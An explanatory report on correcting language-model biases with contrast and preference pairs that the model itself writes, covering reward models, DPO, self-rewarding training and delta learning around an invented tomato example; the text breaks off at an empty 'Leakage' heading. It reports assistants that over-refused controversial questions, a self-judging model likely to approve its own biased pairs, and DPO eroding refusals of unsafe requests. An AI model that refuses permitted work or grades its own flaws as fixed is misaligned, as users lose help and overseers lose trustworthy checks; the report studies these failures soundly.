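# When one model produces both the biased outputs and the contrast data meant to correct them

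## What contrast pairs are and how a model comes to write its own

Language models learn habits in training that their developers did not intend, such as flattering users, padding answers, or claiming more certainty than the evidence allows. A common fix is to train the model further on contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two texts that should differ in only one property, with one text marked "better" or given a different label from the other. When developers first trained assistants on preferences, people supplied the data. Now a language model often writes it, and sometimes it is the same model the developer is trying to correct.

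In an invented example, a company finds that its assistant sounds too sure of itself, so it asks the assistant to write an "overconfident" and a "measured" answer to each of several thousand questions. One question is from a gardener whose tomato plants have yellow lower leaves. The "overconfident" answer is "Your plants definitely lack nitrogen. Feed them and the problem is over." The "measured" answer is "Your plants lack nitrogen, which shows first in the lower leaves. A balanced feed will put this right within two weeks." The second answer drops "definitely" and has a calmer tone, but its diagnosis is just as certain. Neither answer mentions that overwatering and blight also turn lower leaves yellow. Training on this pair would push the assistant towards a calmer tone without teaching it to express doubt.

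*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that under ordinary prompting, most models' hedges ("probably", "I believe") match poorly with how often their answers are right, and that models needed explicit instructions or further training to hedge better. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) used contrast pairs much like the tomato pair to correct stated confidence. The model being trained wrote the faulty half of each pair. As a precaution, an external language model wrote the corrected half, changing the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them but not the factual claims.

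### The terms

In this report, a bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, meaning that the errors lean one way. The standard has to be stated because people can disagree about what counts as a departure. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* gives the sentence "I believe the answer is apple", which one reader might reasonably take as 30% confidence and another as 70%. The company with the tomato problem therefore has to say what it wants, for instance that nearly all the answers its assistant phrases as certain should be right, before anyone can show that the "measured" answer fell short.

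The strictest kind of contrast pair is a counterfactual, made by taking one text and changing only the property in question. For example, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model pad concise answers with redundant phrases. Each pair has to be checked to see whether its halves differ in that property and nothing else. The tomato answers hardly differ in certainty, but they do differ in tone and length, which nobody asked for.

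A preference pair is a contrast pair made of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers use such pairs in two main ways. The first is to fit a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt as a stand-in for human preference. They adjust it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, then usually freeze it and train the assistant by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and changes the assistant directly, so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the size and quality of the preference data limit both methods. With either method, the assistant learns what the developer meant by "measured" only as far as the pairs show it.

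### Four jobs, and who does them

Correcting a bias this way involves four jobs. Somebody names the bias and states the standard. A generator, which can be a model or a person, writes the pairs. A judge, also a model or a person, decides which half of a pair is better or whether the pair is valid. Somebody checks the result, ideally on an outside test set, which people or other systems wrote or labelled without the trained model (the model under correction). In the tomato case, the company named the bias and the assistant wrote both answers. Nobody judged them, because the label followed from the prompt, and whatever the assistant wrote under the heading "measured" counted as chosen.

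Three well-known designs divide the jobs differently.

| Design | Naming the bias | Writing the pair | Judging | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written counterfactual data | People | People | People | People |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | People, through written principles | The trained model | A separate feedback model | Crowdworkers |
| Self-rewarding training (2024) | People, through sample answers and a grading prompt | The trained model | The trained model | GPT-4 and the researchers |

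To write counterfactual data by hand, a person takes an existing text and changes one property, leaving the rest alone as far as possible. The work is slow, but a person reads every text.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tried to make a helpful assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles about harm in plain language. The assistant answered prompts designed to draw out something harmful, then criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, repeating these two steps four times per prompt. Training on the rewritten answers produced a new version of the model, which wrote two fresh answers to each prompt. A feedback model read both alongside a principle and picked the less harmful one. This produced 182,831 comparisons with no human labels for harm. The researchers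 mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and trained the assistant against it. Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation and found those trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels alone. The feedback model was only partly separate from the assistant, since it came from Anthropic's own series of models and, in one variant, was the same helpful assistant that had written the first drafts.

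In January 2024, about a year after the constitutional AI paper, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University had the model they were training judge its answers as well as write them. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They added 1,630 grading examples that an early version of the model had written, all with grades that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of five. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model started the next round. Between the first version and the third, the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.94% to 20.44%.

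People still set the standard in this design, through the sample answers and a grading prompt whose criteria are relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The prompt has no criterion for whether an answer is appropriately confident. A model using it to grade the two tomato answers might well give both full marks, or score the more assured one higher because it sounds more expert. Yuan and colleagues discarded pairs with equal grades, so if both answers got full marks, the tomato question would drop out of the training data without anyone learning why.

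Developers still build training data along these lines. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude, its assistant, uses the company's current constitution to make data for training future Claude models, including responses and rankings of possible responses. People wrote that constitution, but they asked earlier Claude models for input, so the trained model's predecessors had some part in setting the standard too. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method close to the self-rewarding recipe, except that an outside model does the grading. The trained model writes four answers, gpt-oss-120b grades them, and the best and worst form the pair. The team also threw out pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. It could guard against a bias towards length in this way because it had already identified the bias. *G-Zero* (2026) needs no separate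 judge. One model answers the same question with and without a hint, and the answer written with the hint counts as chosen.

### Why developers hand the work to the model

The obvious reason to use a model is cost. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a lecture from his course on training models with human feedback, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. How much this saving helps depends on the task and the budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared the two kinds of preference data at equal spending, assuming a human sample costs about $1.30. Model-made data did better at small budgets. As spending rose, human data caught up on helpfulness but still trailed on summarisation. The pattern held at every assumed price from $1.00 to $1.60 per human sample. These comparisons used win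 rates, which measure general quality, so they don't show how either kind of data affects a particular bias.

Model-written data is quick to produce in large amounts, as well as cheap. A team that changes its mind about what it wants from an assistant would otherwise have to collect thousands of new human labels. Bai and colleagues list avoiding that delay among their motives, since they could rewrite a principle and run the process again. Lambert says that leading models now need synthetic data, by which he means any data another model helped make, to reach the frontier. He adds that the frontier laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

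A less obvious reason is that models seem to learn more smoothly from text that resembles their own. Bai and colleagues used one model both to write the pairs and as the starting point for reinforcement learning, because they suspected that the reward model would work better on the sort of text it had seen in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, tested a similar idea at the Chinese video company Bilibili. To train a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests, they tried preference pairs in which the chosen answer was a refusal written by a person, and pairs in which the model wrote the refusal itself, following an instruction in the system prompt. They kept the second method. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model gave such wording a low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose abilities it already had. The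 model's own refusals caused neither problem. Li and colleagues support this only with a description and one sample pair, and the model has only 1.9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to large models. Still, it is a serious argument for self-written pairs, separate from saving money. The same team cleaned most of its pre-training text with simple rules to avoid bias that a model might introduce.

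### Fewer chances to notice

The more of the four jobs the biased model does, the fewer chances people have to notice the bias. In the tomato example, a person judging the pairs could see that both answers were equally certain and reject the pair. If the assistant judges them, it may again read the second answer as "measured" and approve the pair. An outside test set could still show that the assistant is as overconfident as before, but if the assistant also grades that test, it may mistake the calmer tone for progress. And if nobody had complained and the company had instead asked the assistant to list its own faults, the assistant might not have included overconfidence.

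A model's own contrast pairs may work well for correcting a fault that it can recognise when asked. Constitutional AI worked because the models could recognise a good deal of harm when asked about it, even though they produced harm when not asked. On an earlier set of 221 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, models picked the better one well over 90% of the time, and Bai and colleagues had to write 217 harder ones to test them further. The method is less reliable for faults that the model fails to recognise or that nobody thinks to ask about. The same project had a mild case of this. After too much training, the assistant became harsh with users who asked harmful questions and added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to such prompts. The principles, pairs and feedback model had together produced this behaviour and did not correct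 it. The researchers noticed it in the output and rewrote some of the principles, which seemed to help.

A shared blind spot is a bias that the trained model has in common with its generator or judge, so the correction data do not show it. Unlike random noise, it does not average out. Suppose a judge estimates how sure each answer sounds on a scale of 100 and typically misses by 10 points, sometimes high and sometimes low. Over 10,000 independent answers, the average error shrinks to about a tenth of a point. If the judge instead scores every answer 20 points too low, the average is off by 20 points no matter how many answers are included. Yuan and colleagues noticed that their model's grades varied between attempts, so they had it grade every answer three times and took the mean. This steadies the grades but does not remove a preference that affects all three attempts.

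Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while a model's preferences have little noise but a lot of bias. If that is roughly right, collecting more data helps most with human preferences, because their errors tend to cancel. But people can share biases too. In Anthropic's work before constitutional AI, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. For the later comparisons, Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

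## How a bias present in both halves of a pair drops out of training

Training on a contrast pair moves the model towards whatever the chosen half has more of and away from whatever the rejected half has more of. Anything the two halves contain equally cancels out, so a bias that the generator puts into both is about as strong after training as before. The algebra behind this also covers pairs in which the bias differs only slightly or in the wrong direction.

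### The arithmetic of one pair

Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns two rewards into a probability. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, write it like this, with r(A) for the reward of answer A:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

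Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives s(r(A) − r(B)), where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with s(0) = 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding five points to both would not change it.

Real reward models are neural networks, but a linear one is enough to show the mechanism. It describes each answer by a list of features f, such as length, politeness and confident tone, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The reward is the sum, r = w·f. Training adjusts the weights so that the chosen answers come out as likely winners, which means reducing this loss:

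loss = −log s(w·d), where d = f(chosen) − f(rejected)

The derivative of −log s(z) is −(1 − s(z)), and the derivative of w·d with respect to one weight is the difference in that one feature. A training step moves each weight against the derivative, so:

change in a weight = step size × (1 − s(w·d)) × difference in that feature

The middle factor is the probability the reward model currently gives to the wrong answer winning. It is always positive and is the same for every feature in the pair, so whether a weight rises or falls depends only on how its own feature differs between the halves. If the chosen half has less of the bias, the weight falls and the bias shrinks, and if it has more, the weight rises and the bias grows. The weight does not change if both halves have the same amount.

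A weight that training leaves unchanged may still be nonzero. If a reward model gave higher scores for confidence before training, it will still do so afterwards, and an assistant trained against it will keep receiving those higher scores.

In the tomato example, the feature is confident tone, scored from 0 to 1, with a starting weight of 1 and a step size of 1. The "overconfident" answer scores 0.9, and the assistant's own "measured" answer scores 0.8. The difference is −0.1, s(−0.1) is about 0.475, and the weight changes by 0.525 × −0.1, or about −0.05. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative.

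| Pair | Tone of chosen half | Tone of rejected half | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own "measured" answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| A truly measured answer | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.39 |
| A chosen half that is slightly more confident | 0.95 | 0.9 | +0.02 |
| Two equally confident halves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Three pairs with a truly measured answer would bring the weight from 1 to about zero. It would take about 20 of the assistant's own pairs to do the same. Pairs whose halves are equally confident would never move the weight, however many the company collected.

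The company's real problem, though, was the certainty of the diagnosis rather than the tone. Certainty is a second feature, and it might score 0.9 in both tomato answers, which makes the difference zero. After 20 such pairs, tone would no longer affect the reward, but the reward model would still reward an unsupported diagnosis exactly as much as it did at the start. The true difference might even have the wrong sign, because the "measured" answer explains why the lower leaves turn yellow first and promises recovery within two weeks. A reader could fairly judge it the more certain of the two.

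The formula also implies that a pair can do little to correct overconfidence when its halves differ in several ways at once. Suppose a truly measured answer is also much better organised, and the reward model already scores it 3 points higher overall. The factor 1 − s(3) is only about 0.05, so the same difference in tone that moved the weight by −0.39 now moves it by −0.03, because the reward model already picks the right answer for another reason. The weight on organisation also rises a little, which is unintended. This is a practical reason to use pairs whose halves differ in only one property.

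### The same subtraction in DPO

As Tajwar and colleagues explain, DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as a reward: r(y) = β × (log π(y) − log π_ref(y)). Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and β is a constant. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and differentiating gives the direction in which DPO moves the model's parameters:

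β × (1 − s(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The gradient ∇log π(chosen) is the change in parameters that would raise the probability of the chosen answer fastest. DPO subtracts from it the corresponding gradient for the rejected answer. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both rewards are zero and the factor in front of the bracket is β/2 for every pair. What the model first learns from a pair therefore depends entirely on the bracket. If log-probabilities were linear in the features of an answer, apart from a term common to all answers, the bracket would be the feature difference d, and the reward-model results would apply unchanged.

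Part of the cancellation in DPO is exact even for a real network. A language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word (or piece of a word) given what came before. Both tomato answers open with "Your plants", so the terms for these words are the same in both halves and cancel. The next word is "definitely" in one answer and "lack" in the other, so the model learns to be less likely to write "definitely" after "Your plants". Both answers then say that the plants lack nitrogen, but the words before this differ slightly, so these terms cancel only in part.

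How small can the bracket get? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give an upper limit. If h is the model's internal representation of an answer, meaning the list of numbers that it computes when processing the text, then:

size of [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)] ≤ C × distance between h(chosen) and h(rejected)

C is a finite constant that depends on the pair. The proof applies the mean value theorem, treating each text as a point in a continuous space and assuming that the gradients vary smoothly between them. Texts are discrete, so this is an idealisation, but the result is still a sensible warning that the update must be small when the model writes two near-paraphrases and trains on one against the other.

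Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in four rounds of self-rewarding training with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o-mini as an external judge to score the pairs. Over the rounds, the gap in score between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike. The model's worst answers had improved along with its best ones, so training had less difference between them to learn from.

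Their remedy takes the two halves from different stages of training. For each prompt, the current and initial models each write seven answers, and the current model grades all 14. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen half. The initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected half, unless one of the current model's answers scores as low or lower. Training on these pairs produces a temporary later model, which writes seven more answers per prompt. The best of those replaces the chosen half if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

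On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compared the answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.44% of comparisons after two rounds of this method, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The two runs used similar amounts of computation. Most of the gain came from changing the rejected answers. Llama 3.1 8B reached 29.06% after four rounds that took rejected answers from the initial model but didn't use a temporary later model. The gain was larger for Qwen 2.5 7B (35.90% against 18.14%) and almost absent for Llama 3.1 70B (33.66% against 32.91%).

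Wang and colleagues measured a loss of contrast in general quality. They did not test whether a social or stylistic bias survived, and their remedy would not necessarily help with one, because the distance in their formula is between whole texts. Two answers can differ greatly in quality and organisation and still share the same unwarranted certainty. The update is then large, but none of it concerns certainty. An initial model that is already overconfident will supply overconfident rejected answers, which are then paired with overconfident chosen answers from the current model.

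If a habit has grown during training, old rejected answers could strengthen it, because the newer chosen answers will have more of it than the rejected ones. Answer length is consistent with this. On AlpacaEval, the model's answers were 42% longer than the initial model's after four ordinary rounds, and 56% longer after two rounds of the new method. The longer answers may have been better, and the new method still led when the benchmark corrected for length (27.94% against 19.92%), but a developer worried about padding would want to check the longer answers for it.

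### Copying the chosen half, or steering by the difference

A developer could also ignore the rejected half and fine-tune the model on the chosen answers alone. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods' gradients, and the one for fine-tuning is just ∇log π(chosen), with nothing subtracted. The model then imitates the whole answer, including any bias in it. If the assistant's usual tone scores 0.9 and the chosen answers score 0.8, fine-tuning moves its tone towards 0.8 and roughly stops there. If the chosen answers express the same certainty in their diagnoses as the assistant already did, its certainty stays the same. If a more certain model wrote them, the assistant will pick up that model's certainty. Preference training at least avoids this last problem, because a bias that the outside model puts equally into both halves cancels.

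A steering vector uses the pairs without retraining the model. The developer runs both halves of many pairs through the model and records its activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes. The steering vector is the average of the chosen activations minus the average of the rejected ones. Adding it to the activations while the model answers a new question pushes the answer towards the chosen side. To the extent that activations are sums of separate parts, such as one for tone and one for certainty, a part that is equal in both halves also cancels in the subtraction.

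Averaging can also hide a bias that does vary within pairs. If the "measured" answer is more certain than its counterpart in half the pairs and less certain in the other half, the differences in certainty cancel, and the vector doesn't capture certainty. Preference training on the same mixture has nearly the same problem, because some pairs increase the weight on certainty and others decrease it.

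### Weak answers can still teach

If flaws shared by both answers cancel, they should also do little harm to what the model learns from the pair's other differences. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the gap in quality between two answers, even when neither is better than what it already writes. One of their experiments comes close to testing the arithmetic above directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, which used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, with DPO on answers in which they controlled the number of headings.

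When the chosen answers had three headings and the rejected ones had two, the trained model produced an average of 81.1 headings because it had learned to turn nearly every word into one. When the chosen and rejected answers were swapped, the average fell to 1.1. When both had three headings, the average was 6.1, almost the same as before training. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4, closer to the three in the examples.

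The experiment used one small model and a feature that is easy to count, so subtler habits may not behave as cleanly. Still, it suggests that the self-written tomato pair may work better than it first seemed to. Even if the assistant's "measured" answers are only a little less certain than the rejected ones, training may carry the assistant well past them, perhaps further than anyone wants, as long as the difference is reliable. Pairs where the difference is zero or in the wrong direction are still a problem. In the experiment, pairs with three headings in each half did not change the habit.

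General quality shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller 3B model, so the chosen answers were no better than what it could already write. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered it to 62.7.

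A larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model that averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. Training on pairs that ranked Qwen 2.5 3B's answers above Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised that average to 63.4. The official version of the model, which used answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o grading, scored 63.0. More recently, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reported that on reasoning problems, pairs from two weaker models worked about as well as pairs sorted into correct and incorrect answers.

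The rule has exceptions. Geng and colleagues found that pairing Qwen's 72B model with its 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse, even though the models did differ in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a 1B model lost 0.44 and 0.88 points with two pairings of generators, compared with a gain of 4.80 with the original data. Results on individual benchmarks also don't closely follow the gap between generators. Qwen 3B and 1.5B score almost the same on PopQA, a test of factual recall (15.7 and 15.4), yet Tülu gained 2.1 points on it. On the coding test HumanEval, the 3B model leads by 7.5 points, but Tülu lost 1.8. This doesn't refute the linear account, because a benchmark score mixes many features, but it shows how hard it is to use a visible difference between generators to predict what a model will learn.

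None of these experiments measured a flaw that both generators shared, but the subtraction implies that such flaws survive training. A higher average score is not evidence against this, because a model can gain six points on benchmarks and remain just as overconfident as before.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier, and the proof's conditions matter for self-written pairs. A student trains to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. The student and both teachers are each a direction in a space of many dimensions, and the accuracy of each depends on its angle to the ideal direction. On average, training moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, so an error that both teachers have in equal measure drops out. The student improves if the useful part of that difference outweighs the part that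 reinforces the student's own errors. This usually happens when the teachers are picked at random, because in many dimensions their errors rarely line up with the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

When a model writes its own pairs, the teacher is also the student, so their errors match perfectly. Putting the student in the better teacher's place in the same condition gives a stricter requirement. The worse teacher must have the student's own errors, and more of them in proportion to what it gets right. If the worse teacher has only unrelated errors, pushing the student away from it also pushes the student away from what that teacher got right, and the student gets worse. The gain that Llama 3.1 8B made over a smaller model from the same family would fit this if the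 smaller model makes the same mistakes more often. That seems likely, given how the models are related, but Geng and colleagues didn't check it.

If the company with the overconfident assistant uses the assistant's normal answer as the chosen half, the rejected half has to be more overconfident than normal. A rejected answer that is worse only in some other way won't correct the overconfidence.

### Where the cancellation is only approximate

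In a real network, changing the parameters for one answer also changes the probabilities of other answers, including many that appear in no pair. Cho and colleagues point out that DPO's loss reaches its minimum if the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer. Both answers can therefore become less likely, and some other answer must then become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, cite earlier work that traces part of the drop in the chosen answer's probability to words the two answers share, since making the rejected answer less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

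In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The researchers attribute this to how the network represents words. Each word has a vector, and training on the pair favours words whose vectors point in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Both words are negative, so much of the negative meaning can cancel in the subtraction, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

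They then tried a setup much closer to ordinary practice. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, refusals counted as better, and a separate reward model broke ties. Because the model was already fairly cautious, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On the linear account, those pairs should have left the model's readiness to refuse unchanged, and the pairs with one refusal should have increased it. Instead, after DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

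So training can still change a property that both halves share. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusals became rarer both times, which means the shared property weakened in the first case and strengthened in the second. A developer can't rely on this side effect to reduce a shared bias, since it might just as well strengthen the bias.

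The models were small by today's standards, and the damage was avoidable. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its halves were, adjusted for length, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar halves. Training on those raised the refusal rate. Most of the pairs that scored as too similar contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so the score identified the pairs to remove without anyone having to read them. But this method can only select from the pairs that the generator wrote. If the assistant never wrote an answer that mentions overwatering or blight, the 5% of its tomato pairs that are kept won't include one.

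## Why a model may not write the example that exposes its bias

There are several ways for the right answer to go missing from a model's pairs, and the tomato question can illustrate them.

Suppose the company asks the assistant what makes an answer overconfident, then has it write pairs based on its list. The list might include words like "definitely" and a commanding tone but omit the habit that matters here, which is giving one cause when there are several. The pairs then won't cover that habit, so none will contrast an answer that includes blight among the possible causes with one that leaves it out.

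In a failure of placement, the generator picks the right feature but changes it by the wrong amount. If yellow lower leaves on a tomato plant meant a lack of nitrogen about half the time (an invented figure), the answer "Your plants almost certainly lack nitrogen, though blight is a remote possibility" would still be far too confident, even though it mentions a second cause. "Nobody can tell why a tomato leaf turns yellow" would be too uncertain to help the gardener.

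Leakage means that the bias appears in the half of a contrast pair that should be free of it. For example, the assistant might cautiously write that the plants may lack nitrogen, have had too much water, or have blight, but then rashly promise that a balanced feed will fix the problem within two weeks. If the "overconfident" half makes the same promise, the two promises cancel out in training and the model keeps its habit of making them.

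### Coverage: returning to the same passages

The closest measurements of coverage come from a related task, in which a model writes questions and answers about a document so that another model can learn its contents. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) examined which parts of a document such questions draw on. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, received chunks of a machine-learning paper, a collection of long clinical documents and a collection of research papers. The models were prompted in five ways, for things such as factual questions, summaries or practical uses. The larger model marked the passages that supported each question or request.

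On the single paper, about 4,000 of these items drew on 93% to 94% of the text. On the larger collections, about 65,000 items still left 14% to 25% of the clinical text and 18% to 22% of the research papers unused. Most of the coverage came early, after which the generators increasingly reused the same text. Coverage would also level off somewhat under random selection, because later picks would often land on text already used, but the repeats would be spread fairly evenly. Here, even under one kind of prompt, much of the text was either untouched or used many times.

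Varying the prompt helped less than one might hope. To compare two prompts, Alimaskina and colleagues divided the amount of text both used by the amount either used, so 1 means identical choices and 0 means no overlap. The average was between 0.55 and 0.68 on the single paper and about 0.39 to 0.46 on the collections. If the five prompts had each independently covered an equal share of the paper, and together covered 93% of it, the overlap would have been only about 0.26. The exact figures may be somewhat unreliable because one of the two generators also did the marking.

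Presentation partly determined which passages the questions drew on. Questions were often about text near headings, lists, citations and dense blocks of numbers. When the researchers put a banner above a dull paragraph labeling it the most important passage, the share of questions that drew on that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was unchanged.

Bias pairs have no source document, so the comparison is only an analogy. Still, a model that writes thousands of pairs about overconfidence has to choose what to vary in each one. If it favors conspicuous features here too, it will repeatedly vary the word "definitely" and seldom vary whether a cause is left out, because an omission isn't visible in the text. Asking for another thousand pairs, or rewording the request, would then mostly produce more pairs of the same kind.

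Alimaskina and colleagues also tried two changes to the procedure. They planted fragments of leftover web-page code in the documents and counted how many questions were about that code, averaging over six generators.

| Procedure | Single paper | Clinical documents | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four questions at once, each on a different aspect | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
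| A target sentence fixed in advance for each question | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Taking the choice away from the generator worked better than asking it for variety. But a question tied to one sentence can miss problems that appear only across several. For example, each sentence of an answer about tomatoes could be reasonable while the whole answer is overconfident because of what it omits.

### Placement: too far, or not far enough

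To measure placement, a researcher needs to know how large a change would have been enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked this out by using datasets so small that they could test every possible input. In the first, the model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given only age and education. In the second, it predicted whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. In the third, it predicted whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

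Seven models answered for every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset. Whether or not the answers were true, they gave the researchers a complete map of each model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. Each model then had to edit each input so that its own answer would be the opposite, once with no further conditions and once with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work.

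An edit is valid if the model does change its answer when it sees the edited input in a fresh conversation. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have done the job. Mayne and colleagues measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance:

distance = average over all features of (change in the feature / full range of the feature)

Houses in the dataset have one to five bedrooms, so going from three to four covers a quarter of the range. With the other three features unchanged, the distance is 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest edit that would have flipped its answer. It measures how far a valid edit overshot, as a fraction of the largest distance in the dataset.

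The averages over the seven models, calculated from the results for each model, show a trade-off.

| Dataset | Free edits that were valid | Their excess distance | "Smallest" edits that were valid | Their excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

With no further conditions, the models nearly always flipped their own answers, though DeepSeek-R1 70B did so only 77.5% of the time on house prices. But the models changed far more than they needed to, and only 2.89% of these edits were the smallest that would flip the answer. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it set every feature to the dataset's maximum in 46% of cases.

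When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually failed to cross the boundary. The valid edits were now close to minimal, largely because they came from inputs that were already near the boundary. Exact matches rose to an average of 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Llama 3.3 70B's boundary appears too stable to explain most of its failed edits. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and had the model answer each version with more random sampling. Its answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed did so under all 50 wordings. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result either. In a separate test, models had to pick the closest of four houses by Gower's distance, where guessing would score 25%. The four models without built-in reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, while the three reasoning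 models scored 98% or more, and o3 got every one right. Yet only 40% of o3's "smallest" house edits were valid. The trade-off also held under other distance measures and, for Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, under 20 rewordings of the request.

A better explanation is that the models weren't predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found that it calculated distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to an outside model it couldn't consult. They then gave it a six-step plan that required it to imagine its own answer to each candidate edit. It followed the plan, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its self-predictions seemed wrong.

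The tasks were artificial, with at most four features, and none of the models is newer than April 2025. There is some evidence of the same problem in ordinary text. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar found that models' edits often failed to change the models' own answers, especially on mathematics problems, and that the amount of text they changed varied widely.

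This may apply only partly to training data, because Mayne and colleagues studied explanations of predictions and did not train a model on the edits. A contrast pair should reflect the developer's standard, not the model's own boundary, so a generator that doesn't know its boundary might still write good pairs if it had the standard in usable terms. Small edits are also less of a problem in preference training. An edit that stops short of the boundary is misleading as an explanation, but Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings suggests that a model can learn a lot from small, consistent differences in the right direction. Stopping short does more harm when the two halves of a pair have different labels, because the model then learns a new label for a text that hasn't really changed.

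The overshooting is a more direct reason for concern. The halves of a contrast pair should differ in one property, but a pair like o3's houses differs in every feature at once. A "measured" tomato answer that hedges every clause, runs to three paragraphs and sends the gardener to a professional has the same defect. The obvious remedy is to ask for a smaller change, but these models did badly when asked for one.

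### Leakage: the habit in the clean half

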